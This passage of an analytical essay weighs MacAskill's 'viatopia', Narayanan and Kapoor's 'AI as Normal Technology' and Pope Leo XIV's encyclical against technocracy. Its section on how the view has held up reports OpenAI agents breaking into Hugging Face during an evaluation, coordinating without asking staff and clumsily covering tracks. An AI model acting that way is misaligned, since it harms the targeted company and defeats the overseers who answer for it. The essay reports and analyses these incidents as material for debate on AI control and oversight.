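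Theories of wellbeing also disagree about whether powerlessness harms people. If only experience matters, it harms them only when it makes them unhappy. If autonomy is good in itself, it harms them even when they don't miss having power. If wellbeing means getting what you want, it harms them only if they want power, and their rulers might control what they want. Forethought expects that a dictator with advanced AI could design a population that sincerely approved of the regime. On a simple desire theory, powerlessness wouldn't harm those people. That is a good reason to reject the simple theory, or at least to ask how people came by their desires.

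Taking away people's influence may also wrong them in a way that no score measures. If a guardian takes over a competent adult's savings without her consent and doubles them, she is richer, but he has still wronged her. MacAskill leaves open whether a great future must come about by a just or legitimate process, which may be the main question for people who object to losing their influence.

### Viatopia and who would steer

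MacAskill doesn't think anyone should choose the best future now, because people who designed utopias in the past got them badly wrong. He proposes "viatopia" instead. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as an intermediate stage in which society is "on track for a near-best future" even if nobody yet knows what that future will be. Lost hikers can similarly climb to higher ground and look around before they know where to go. Viatopia is supposed to help people choose between urgent aims, such as curing diseases sooner and developing AI more slowly, whereas protopia deals with problems one at a time.

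The essay gives a provisional list of what such a society would need. Wealth, scientific knowledge, trade, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe would help with almost any goal. People would also choose better if they kept many futures possible, had the time and motivation to reflect on their values, and debated in ways that favoured better arguments. These arrangements would also need to be hard to overturn.

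Most of this list would be worth having even if common-sense utopia were nearly as good as the best possible future. To that extent, viatopia is a real third option, and people can work towards it without settling disputes about galaxies.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill describes a viatopia as a society that *can* guide itself to a near-best outcome, but his 2026 definition requires it to be *on track* for one. Suppose most people in a rich, peaceful society decide that they have enough and don't want to settle other stars. Their society may still be able to guide itself to a near-best outcome. On a linear view, though, it is no longer on track for one, so someone committed to the 2026 definition has a reason to persuade them otherwise.

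This is likely to come up because, as the forum post *Viatopia and Buy-In* points out, most people don't try to maximise even the value of their own lives. The post suggests that viatopia could keep people more than satisfied while its institutions "gently encourage" them to converge on something better. If the encouragement came from a superintelligence that also supplied their income, they might find it hard to refuse.

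The *Viatopia* essay says only that "society" would steer, which could mean a world parliament, a small committee or AI advisers. Keeping options open also takes power. If a company launched probes to claim the nearest stars, it would close off choices for everyone else, and somebody would have to stop it. Forethought describes one possible tool, an AI that enforces a constitution indefinitely and checks later systems against stored copies of itself. Such an AI could protect a viatopia or a dictatorship equally well from being overturned.

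MacAskill doesn't want a dictatorship, and one of his practical priorities is reducing the risk that a few people gain too much power. He also told 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

Viatopia is a third option only if its people may settle for less than the best. If they may, they might stop at common-sense utopia and, on a linear view, lose almost all the value they could have achieved. Otherwise viatopia is a postponed utopia, and someone needs the authority to make people who are already content keep pursuing a better future.

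## AI as normal technology

MacAskill and *AI 2027* prepare for AI that could transform the world quite soon. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think the change will take decades, which would give people time to adjust. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, makes the fullest case that neither utopia nor dystopia is the likely outcome.

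Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" to mean that it is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. The word doesn't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. Yascha Mounk, interviewing Narayanan for Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, replied that something on the scale of electricity still feels pretty abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor have since admitted that "AI as Technology" would have been a more accurate title, though a less effective one.

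"AI as Normal Technology" presents its view as a description of today's AI, a prediction and a recommendation. This makes the view harder to test, because the prediction could fail while the advice remained good. The paper calls the prediction a median expectation and doesn't try to see beyond it. It notes that somebody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have prepared for factories but not for computers.

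### Why change could take decades

A new AI model affects the economy only after several steps. If researchers train a model that drafts good contracts, a software company still has to build a product that keeps clients' files confidential, and lawyers have to learn when to trust it. Law firms, insurers and courts may then have to change how they charge, train beginners and assign blame for mistakes. In his conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan calls these stages capabilities, products, early adoption and adaptation. He thinks adaptation takes decades and has barely started even in software engineering, where people took up AI unusually fast.

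His main precedent is electricity. Factory owners first swapped their steam engines for electric motors and gained little. It took about forty years to work out that small motors could go anywhere, which let owners rearrange the whole factory around a production line and train workers differently.

Progress is also slower when mistakes are harmful. The program AlphaZero learned to beat every human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Driverless cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but the process took more than twenty years because nobody could let early versions learn by crashing. Medical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. Much of the knowledge in an organisation also isn't written down, so an AI system can't simply read it.

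Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that AI will stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. Scott Alexander of the *AI 2027* team was surprised that they said so little about AI that improves itself. They answered that a better design can't remove obstacles outside the machine, but conceded that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does start improving itself.

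Electricity may be a poor guide to how quickly people will adopt AI, because a motor couldn't help anyone redesign a factory. An AI system that drafts contracts might also write the training course for lawyers who use it and the new insurance policy. It couldn't make a tumour respond to a drug sooner or make judges trust it. AI could therefore shorten some of the delays, and the argument that adoption will take decades holds only if the others affect most of the economy.

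### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the important quantity is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People who fear superintelligence often focus on intelligence instead, imagining a line that runs from mice through chimpanzees to humans, with AI far beyond us. Modern humans can alter the climate, though their brains hardly differ from those of their distant ancestors, because they have more knowledge and better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another tool, so they would compare AI acting alone with people using AI.

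In chess, a grandmaster with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever it suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like chess. They publicly predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

Alexander objected that there is no reason to expect evolution to have made humans perfect forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never said biology sets the limit on forecasting. In their view, chance makes many events unpredictable, and a trained team with simple tools can already extract nearly everything useful from the available data. Only forecasting contests can settle how much room for improvement remains.

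The distinction between intelligence and power also shapes Narayanan and Kapoor's approach to safety. They describe a chain in which growing capabilities give AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of control. Many safety researchers expect very capable systems to become powerful regardless, so they try to give the systems good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep the systems from gaining that power. An AI system that can't move money or change its own permissions can do less harm, whatever its goals. But the company using the system decides whether to grant those permissions, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that it may do so to keep up with its rivals.

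### More steering and less rowing

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and checking AI. Narayanan compares the future office worker to a crane operator, who controls a machine that lifts far more than any labourer could. He also compares the change to the move from rowing boats, whose crews choose the direction while rowing, to modern ships, which have engines to move them and specialists to steer them.

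He thinks plenty of work would remain, and software engineering is an example. Before AI, writing and debugging code was only about a third of an engineer's job. The rest was deciding what customers needed, then testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for the result. If AI cut coding time to zero and the rest took as long as before, an engineer would finish in two-thirds of the time, so output would rise by half rather than tenfold.

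AI also has to be reliable before people can stop watching it. If an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) scores 70% on a test, it might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any of them. An employer could automate 70% of the tasks in the first case and almost none in the second, but both agents would get the same score on the usual tests. Narayanan's team measured reliability separately from accuracy for models released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

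He concludes that, for now, an agent can have any two of these properties but not all three: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling tasks where mistakes are serious. This leaves a large role for human checkers today. It supports the long-term prediction less strongly, because agents could become reliable enough to have all three, as he hopes they will.

### Preparing for harm or concentrating control

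Narayanan and Kapoor prefer making society better at withstanding harm from AI, which they call resilience, to restricting control of powerful systems to a very small group. They think nobody can predict AI's social effects well enough to prevent every harm, so governments should be ready to respond quickly to the ones that appear.

Suppose a government worries that criminals will use AI to attack hospital computers. It could allow only two approved companies to run powerful models, or help hospitals repair weak software, keep backups and practise working on paper. The backups would also help against criminals who don't use AI, and they would still work if someone stole a model from an approved company. The restriction would protect hospitals only while both companies stayed secure and honest, and it would give those companies enormous influence, like OpenBrain's in the slowdown ending of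 *AI 2027*.

The case for resilience depends partly on whether AI turns out to be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if it does, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse, since AI's main harms would then include familiar ones such as inequality. They don't oppose regulation in general, and a review in the law journal Jotwell notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws about present harms, including deepfakes and lost jobs.

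Resilience has a limit, because nobody can recover from extinction. It could also fail against erasure, because a society that adapted calmly to every small loss of influence would look very resilient and could still end up powerless.

### How the view has held up

The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. At that pace, half a percentage point a month, reaching 90% would take more than eleven years. Adoption often speeds up after a slow start, so this calculation is not a forecast.

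The survey figure doesn't show how much each firm uses AI, a weakness Narayanan and Kapoor have pointed out in other people's statistics. A bakery that drafts its adverts with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that processes every loan with AI. The intensity of use could therefore be rising much faster than the share of firms using AI, or hardly at all. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor found that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after those models came out.

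Measured capabilities have risen much faster. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that humans can solve, the best score rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September on the ARC Prize Foundation's standard set-up. This doesn't directly contradict the essay, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that AI might soon master most existing tests without being ready to replace workers. But if their view is compatible with nearly any advance in AI, such advances can't support it either, and the evidence has to come from how people use AI.

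During an evaluation in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, thought this should alarm every company that uses agents. The attack also challenged Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, because nobody had deployed these agents to customers.

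Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledged this two months later in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They now want companies to be legally liable for what their AI agents do, and want standards for how the companies run themselves.

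They think other parts of their view held up. They say that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, and that the agents attracted wide attention while still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. They take this as support for their expectation that dangers will grow gradually enough for people to respond. But clumsy agents are the ones people catch. If others had hidden successfully, the public record would look the same, so it can't show that warnings always come first.

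They have also become less confident about controlling AI. In 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". By September 2026 they described control as an unsolved problem that needed new research as agents became more capable, though they remained cautiously optimistic. The change is sensible, but it brings them closer to the safety researchers they had been arguing with and weakens their original claim that people can stay in control without technical breakthroughs.

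Other critics doubted that claim from the start. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, says that better governance and progress on AI alignment are urgent, and suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain why people read the essay, but it isn't evidence against its argument. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) makes a more useful objection, that AI is far harder to understand than electricity or the internet. This makes it harder to predict when AI will fail.

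### Common ground with *AI 2027*

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with three of the writers of *AI 2027*. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points of agreement, several of them about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

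*AI 2027* predicts that strong AGI will probably arrive within the decade, once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long experience in the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

The two groups agree on more policies than their forecasts would suggest. Both say that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably share our values, and that today's AI must not control nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and public reports on safety. They also think a secret, rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous, so they want governments to watch for one.

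According to a footnote, the *AI 2027* writers think it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI one day, after rigorous proof that it was safe. Narayanan, by contrast, said in his talk that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people is "already dystopian", even if the AI has good goals. He objects to the loss of human dignity and democratic control in itself, as many people who worry about erasure do.

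### Would supervisors still have influence?

If people keep only the job of supervising AI, it isn't obvious whether they have kept their influence or lost it.

Narayanan argues that people who supervise AI instead of doing the work themselves keep their power, and may gain some. A ship's captain doesn't row, but has more say over where the ship goes than the rowers do. Institutions would also still need supervisors, and Kulveit and colleagues think that needing people is one reason institutions treat them well. If no hospital could discharge a patient without a nurse's signature, nurses could bring a hospital to a halt by refusing to sign, even if AI did everything else.

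The opposite answer is that supervision could be the last stage of losing influence. Supervisors might not understand what they approve. If an AI system sends one person 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, that person has about 29 seconds for each. If the system is right 99% of the time, ten of the decisions are wrong, and anyone who stops to look for them falls behind colleagues who approve everything. Before long, supervisors may no longer know how to do the work, and so couldn't recognise a mistake even if they had an hour to check.

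Narayanan also worries that treating agents as "black boxes", which do a job without showing how, would lead people to give up control gradually. He warns of a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and lose whatever skill they had. His remedy is to learn a task before handing it over, and he spends about ten hours a week learning new subjects and ways of working with AI. A clerk with 1,000 decisions to approve can't arrange the week the way a professor can.

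The agents may also act without waiting for supervision. *Fragments* (2026) quotes Ezra Klein's remark that, in all the messages OpenAI's agents exchanged, none asked the company's staff whether they wanted the agents to coordinate. This was one company's failure, and better controls could have forced the agents to ask. But employing supervisors achieves nothing if the agents can bypass them.

Supervisors can also control a machine perfectly without influencing its purpose. A loan officer who checks AI decisions can correct a mistake about an applicant's income, but the bank's directors decide whom the bank wants to lend to. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that people who write about losing control often don't define control first. Here it could mean stopping the machine, choosing its goals or having a share in that choice, and the loan officer might have only the first.

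Most people might not be supervisors. If ten people supervising AI can do work that once took a hundred, humans are still in charge, but the other ninety no longer have a role in that work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for human work to keep growing, so that there would be enough jobs for everyone. If they are wrong, a world in which humans supervise all AI could still be technocratic.

People may not keep even the job of steering. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of a chief executive's decisions, and asks what people would then have left to do. Leontief had a similar worry about computers. Narayanan would probably reply that people will still decide what is worth doing. Whether they will is partly a political question. He says that keeping AI from running companies will take policy and hard work, and that nobody can guarantee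 the outcome.

Supervision preserves influence if supervisors understand the work, can stop it without being punished, and choose its goals together with the people it affects. The essay makes a good case that such jobs could exist, but it doesn't show that employers or governments would create them when a cheaper kind of supervision, which gave supervisors less influence, was available.

### What to watch for

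Events in the next few years may not decide between this view and that of *AI 2027* as clearly as people hope. At the July 2025 workshop that led to the joint statement, members of both groups looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Both groups expect AI to master most existing tests soon, and neither would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029.

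We would learn more from success at such errands than from failure. According to a comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked straight away in 2025 or 2026. Some of the other tests below come from the two authors' predictions, and the rest follow from the argument about supervision.

| What to watch | Would support the view | Would count against it |
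|---|---|---|
| Use at work | Hours of use grow slowly, even as AI improves quickly | Whole industries reorganise around AI within two or three years |
| Reliability | Agents still need checking wherever mistakes are serious | General-purpose agents do such work alone, with fewer serious errors than people |
| Strong AGI | Progress depends on long practice in each industry | Someone develops and deploys it by about 2035 |
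| Forecasting and persuasion | Trained teams with simple tools keep up with AI | AI clearly beats them at predicting elections, or at persuading people to act against their interests |
| Rogue agents | Companies catch them early, and known controls stop them | Agents cause serious harm despite those controls, or hide for months |
| Supervision | Supervisors often overrule AI and can halt it | Supervisors approve nearly everything, or employers remove them |

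Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that some earlier persuasion experiments measured only whether people gave up a small bonus to charity, which many people do willingly. An AI system that raised more money than professional fundraisers would be impressive, but one that persuaded people to do something they had good reason to refuse would be stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

Supervisors' decisions would be the best evidence about erasure, and employers could start recording them now. A low rate of overruling is ambiguous by itself, because the AI might be right. An employer could test whether supervisors notice errors by adding known mistakes to the queue, as airport security does with fake images of weapons, and counting how many they catch.

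## The encyclical Magnifica Humanitas and the objection to technocracy

Narayanan objects to AI running companies, even if it runs them well, because people would lose dignity and democratic control. Pope Leo XIV (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or papal letter that ranks among the Catholic Church's most authoritative teaching documents. According to Australian Catholic University's *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical*, he released it on 25 May 2026 but dated it 15 May, the anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. Leo XIII wrote that 1891 encyclical in response to the Industrial Revolution.

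### The technocratic paradigm

Leo mainly objects to the "technocratic paradigm", the habit of letting efficiency, control and profit alone settle personal, social and economic questions. *Building Babel or Rebuilding Jerusalem* (Longo, 2026), a law professor's close reading of the encyclical's third chapter, quotes his warning that technology then becomes "the standard by which everything is judged". For example, a school might buy software as a tool to raise test scores, but if it later drops music because the software can't mark it, the school is letting the software's limits determine its purpose.

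Leo took the phrase from Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical *Laudato Si'*. Francis was drawing on the theologian Romano Guardini's 1950 book *The End of the Modern World*, according to The Distributist Review's *The Power of Humility in the Technocratic Age*. An article in The New Atlantis argues that Francis was rejecting a philosophy about technology, not science or modern life as such. Leo applies the idea to AI, which he thinks has sped up the old problem of people gaining power faster than they learn to use it well.

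The encyclical's objection to technocracy is mostly a worry about gradual change. Crisis Magazine's *The Pope Against Technocracy* contrasts this worry with fears of a war against machines. On that reading, Leo fears that companies and states, guided by a few experts, will slowly reorganise society while human life loses value, which would be erasure.

### A utopia that works

Suppose a care home puts sensors in every room and lets an AI system run the place. Falls drop by half, the food improves and the fees go down, so the home succeeds by its own targets. But the residents rarely see another person, and nobody asked them about the change.

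Leo could object that the home has the wrong targets, since he attacks the idea that a full life means having more, reducing weakness and controlling everything. He could also object that the residents had no part in choosing the targets. The home could answer the first objection by adding companionship to its targets and hiring visitors. But it could do that without consulting the residents, so the second objection would remain.

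Leo also writes, in a passage Longo quotes, that a more moral AI "is not enough if that morality is determined by a few". Many safety researchers would call the well-behaved superintelligence in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* a success, but Leo would still object that a small committee controlled it.

Leo also writes that the quality of a civilisation depends on the care it can offer, not on the power of its means. The future of the comfortable, dwindling population in the first section would pass this test, because those people get excellent care. To object to that future, Leo needs his separate principle that communities should make their own choices.

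### Limits and transhumanism

Leo criticises transhumanism and posthumanism for treating human imperfection as something to remove. He thinks limits are part of a good life. Where Peter Is' *Leo's First Encyclical* quotes his example that an algorithm's makers must correct its errors, while a person's error can be "the beginning of a profound change". According to The Catholic Herald (2026), Cardinal Fernández said at the launch that limits leave room for compassion, and warned that escaping all suffering might also extinguish love.

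This argument has some merit, since people who could never lose anything might have little reason to look after each other. But it supports only having some limits, and doesn't establish which ones to keep. Cataracts also give neighbours a chance to be kind, and nobody thinks this is a reason to withhold surgery. Leo agrees that technology can heal, so he needs a reason why healing should stop short of, say, a healthy 170th birthday. The value of compassion doesn't supply one, because people of 170 could still need each other.

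### Private power and shared decisions

Much of the third chapter is about who controls AI. Leo writes that large companies, more than states, control data, computing power and infrastructure, and that such concentrated power tends to escape public oversight. He also draws attention to the poorly paid people who label data and moderate content, and to the children who mine materials for the hardware.

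He wants to "disarm" AI, which means freeing it from competition between countries and between companies without rejecting the technology. This is hard because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, anyone who stops competing while others continue falls behind.

Leo's alternative relies on subsidiarity, the principle that larger bodies shouldn't take over decisions that smaller ones can make for themselves. He wants communities to be able to make choices and corrections, not only check a system after somebody else has installed it. If a city planned to use AI to allocate public housing, technocratic officials would buy the system and publish its error rate. Under Leo's principle, tenants would help decide beforehand what counts as need, and could change the rules later.

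That would take months longer. Longo reads the encyclical as an attempt to accompany social change rather than slow it. But shared decisions usually take longer, and anyone who wants them has to accept some delay.

An essay in the National Catholic Reporter connects this to "synodality", the Church's practice of seeking the truth together. It contrasts technocracy, in which specialists optimise systems for everyone else, with synodality, in which communities work out together what future to build. The Church's own practice is a shaky model, though, because members of a synod discuss and vote on proposals but the pope has the final say. A government that listened to everybody and then did what its experts had already recommended would still be technocratic.

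### What a non-believer could accept

Leo addresses all people of goodwill as well as Catholics, but he doesn't pretend to be neutral. The theologian Anna Rowlands told the launch audience that he was applying the Gospel to the cultures of AI (*Address by Anna Rowlands*, 2026). Some of his claims depend more on Christian doctrine than others do.

| Claim | Religious basis | What a secular reader could accept |
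|---|---|---|
| AI is not morally neutral | None needed | Designers choose what a system measures and ignores |
| Communities should make their own choices | Catholic social teaching | Local knowledge and consent matter; EU law also contains a principle of subsidiarity |
| AI's benefits should reach everyone | The goods of creation are meant for all | Public research and millions of people's writing helped to create AI |
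| Worth doesn't depend on ability | Dignity is a gift from God | Human rights belong to everyone, whatever they can do |
| Limits deserve protection | Weakness opens people to God and to each other | Some limits help people to care for each other |
| People truly become "more than human" through grace | Christian belief about salvation | Nothing |

Almost all of the objection to technocracy still holds without religion, because it rests mainly on the first three rows. Compact's *The Thinker Who Foresaw Pope Leo's Critique of AI* warns that secular critics who endorse the encyclical may put off saying what they think a good life is. They need an answer to oppose transhumanism, but not to object when a company decides the answer for them.

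The encyclical's claim that people's worth does not depend on their abilities matters most to the successionist case. If worth came from intelligence or the capacity for joy, a machine with more of either could have a stronger claim to the future. Leo avoids this conclusion because he thinks worth is a gift from God. A secular reader can also refuse to rank people by ability, but still has to explain what a conscious machine would be owed.

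### What "superhuman" leaves out

The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes a similar complaint in her 2024 *Noema* essay, *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, without appealing to theology. She argues that calling AI "superhuman" erases what matters most about being human.

She begins with the word "superhuman", which she takes to mean "human, but more so". Superman fits this definition because he can fly but also loves, grieves and doubts. A cheetah can outrun us, but nobody calls it superhuman. She thinks AI systems feel nothing, so calling them superhuman implies that feeling was never an important part of being human.

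Vallor finds the same omission in definitions of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, and OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by "economically valuable work". An afternoon playing with your daughter doesn't count as intelligent on OpenAI's definition, because nobody would pay for it. At a conference in September 2023, Vallor asked Bengio if people weren't more than problem-solvers. He asked in reply whether she didn't think her brain was a machine.

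The point about the word "superhuman" seems weak. People often call chess programs superhuman without concluding that humans are only chess players. A definition can also serve a narrow purpose, as when a bank defines a good customer without mentioning kindness. Vallor admits she isn't sure what Bengio believes, and he may have meant that machines could eventually do everything a brain does, which he could think while also believing that brains do a great deal.

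Her better evidence is anecdotal, but it is at least about how people see themselves. She says that when somebody points out in a lecture or an online forum that ChatGPT is only generating likely language, someone will usually reply, quite seriously, "But so are we."

Vallor describes the erasure of the idea that people are more than their output, which could happen even if everybody kept their jobs and votes. This differs from the complaint that talk of superintelligence is a strategy for power, since sincere talk of it could erase the idea just as well.

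### From a lost idea to lost influence

Without the concept, people could lose real influence, for example as jurors. Suppose an AI system reached the right verdict more often than a jury of twelve citizens. People would still have a reason to keep the jury if they believed that citizens should judge one another, but not if they saw jurors only as slow, error-prone processors of evidence.

The loss could then be hard to reverse, because after forty years without juries, few citizens would have practised weighing evidence about a stranger. In Comment's *Seeing AI, Seeing Ourselves*, Vallor calls the decline of unused moral and political reasoning "moral deskilling". The legal scholar Anna Su (2026), in *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*, takes a similar idea from Thomas Aquinas, who held that people form virtues by repeated action, so they also wear away through disuse.

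But people can lose influence through competition without changing their idea of humanity, as in the example of the two banks. They can also keep influence while the powerful think little of them. Vallor notes that industrial employers long treated workers as inefficient machines, and that labour movements fought back. Those workers could strike because employers needed them.

The concept probably matters most where competition doesn't force institutions to replace people with AI, as in courts, schools and parliaments. These institutions keep people in their roles partly because voters value human judgment there, and that could end quite quickly if voters changed their minds. Researchers could test the concept's effect by describing the same AI judge to one group as "superhuman" and to another as "more accurate on tests", then asking both groups whether it should replace juries.

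Vallor is hopeful that AI will make people value what it lacks. She borrows the philosopher Albert Borgmann's example that people came to value home cooking more, as a creative and social practice, after the microwave oven arrived. But a citizen who misses juries can't bring them back alone the way anyone with a kitchen can take up cooking again.

### Babel or Jerusalem?

Leo writes that the first choice is "not between a 'yes' or a 'no' to technology" but between building Babel and rebuilding Jerusalem. In Genesis, the people of Babel build a tower to reach heaven, and God scatters them. In the Book of Nehemiah, families, priests and craftsmen each repair part of Jerusalem's ruined wall.

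The encyclical's contrast between Babel and Jerusalem differs from the utopia-or-dystopia framing because neither city stands for a level of comfort. Babel could be rich and healthy while Jerusalem is poor and half finished. Communities that decided together could also choose many different futures, including the middling ones that the utopia-or-dystopia framing leaves out.

The choice between Babel and Jerusalem also concerns what people are trying to achieve, as well as how they decide. Su describes the people of Babel as a united humanity, and in Genesis they agree on the plan among themselves. Leo objects to their purpose, which he calls self-affirmation and an attempt to reach heaven without God's blessing. If every community on Earth discussed uploading itself for twenty years and then voted for it, they would be using a procedure like Jerusalem's to pursue a purpose like Babel's. Leo's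 view of transhumanism suggests he would still object.

Jerusalem is also less inclusive in the Bible than in the encyclical. Nehemiah arrives with the backing of the Persian king and tells hostile neighbours that they have no share in the city. Someone has to decide who belongs to a community before it can decide anything together. In a dispute about AI, the people affected may live on another continent.

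Su has a different worry, that the choice between the two cities assumes the people choosing will stay the same. If AI makes decisions for people and shapes their feelings, they may lose the judgment they need to tell the cities apart. This is a serious problem for any proposal that relies on communities to choose well, including viatopia.

The blog post *On Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) objects that Leo skips what it calls "question zero", whether certain AI systems should exist at all and with what democratic mandate. The criticism is partly fair, because a town that may choose how to use a system but not whether to use it has only a small part in the decision. But Leo's phrase "choices and corrections" could include refusal, and he comes close to refusing AI in war when he writes that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable.

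### Enforcement and progress

Soto, in a newspaper column also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, complains that Leo calls for regulation and transparency without explaining how to implement them. *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026), a review in UnHerd, says he is too polite about wealth and points out that Pius XI condemned a "despotic economic dictatorship" in 1931.

The pope's defenders reply that he never meant to write a policy blueprint. The National Catholic Reporter essay quotes his description of Catholic social teaching as "a process of shared discernment" rather than a handbook. He does name some tools, including independent audits, fair access to data and ways to appeal.

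A pope can reasonably leave the details to legislators, but Leo does not explain who has the power to make technology companies submit to an audit or obey its findings. He needs to, because he writes that some of these companies have more resources than many governments. *Rerum Novarum* was more definite about this because it defended labour unions, which could pressure employers directly.

Soto also thinks Leo may underestimate AI's benefits by dwelling on lost jobs, manipulation and war. Defenders answer that Leo isn't against technology. Archbishop Weisenburger told the National Catholic Reporter that the choice is between uses that undermine human dignity and uses that safeguard it. Leo writes that innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation.

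That answers the charge of hostility but not the worry about delay. If a year of consultation delays a system that detects cancer early, some people will die who could have been saved. A patient might reasonably want the cancer test now and a long public debate about AI in policing. Subsidiarity allows different procedures for different cases, but it provides no way to weigh lives lost to delay against people's share in the decision.

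Others think Leo underestimates what AI could become. Su reports Yuval Levin's criticism that Leo defines AI too narrowly to account for how much it could change the world. In Engelsberg Ideas' *What the Vatican gets right, and wrong, about AI*, the writer Joshua Treviño warns that the Church's description of AI as an unconscious statistical mechanism may become outdated. If it did, Leo's contrast between people and machines would need more defence, but his objection to technocracy would not, because a few people could still impose a wise and conscious AI on everyone else.
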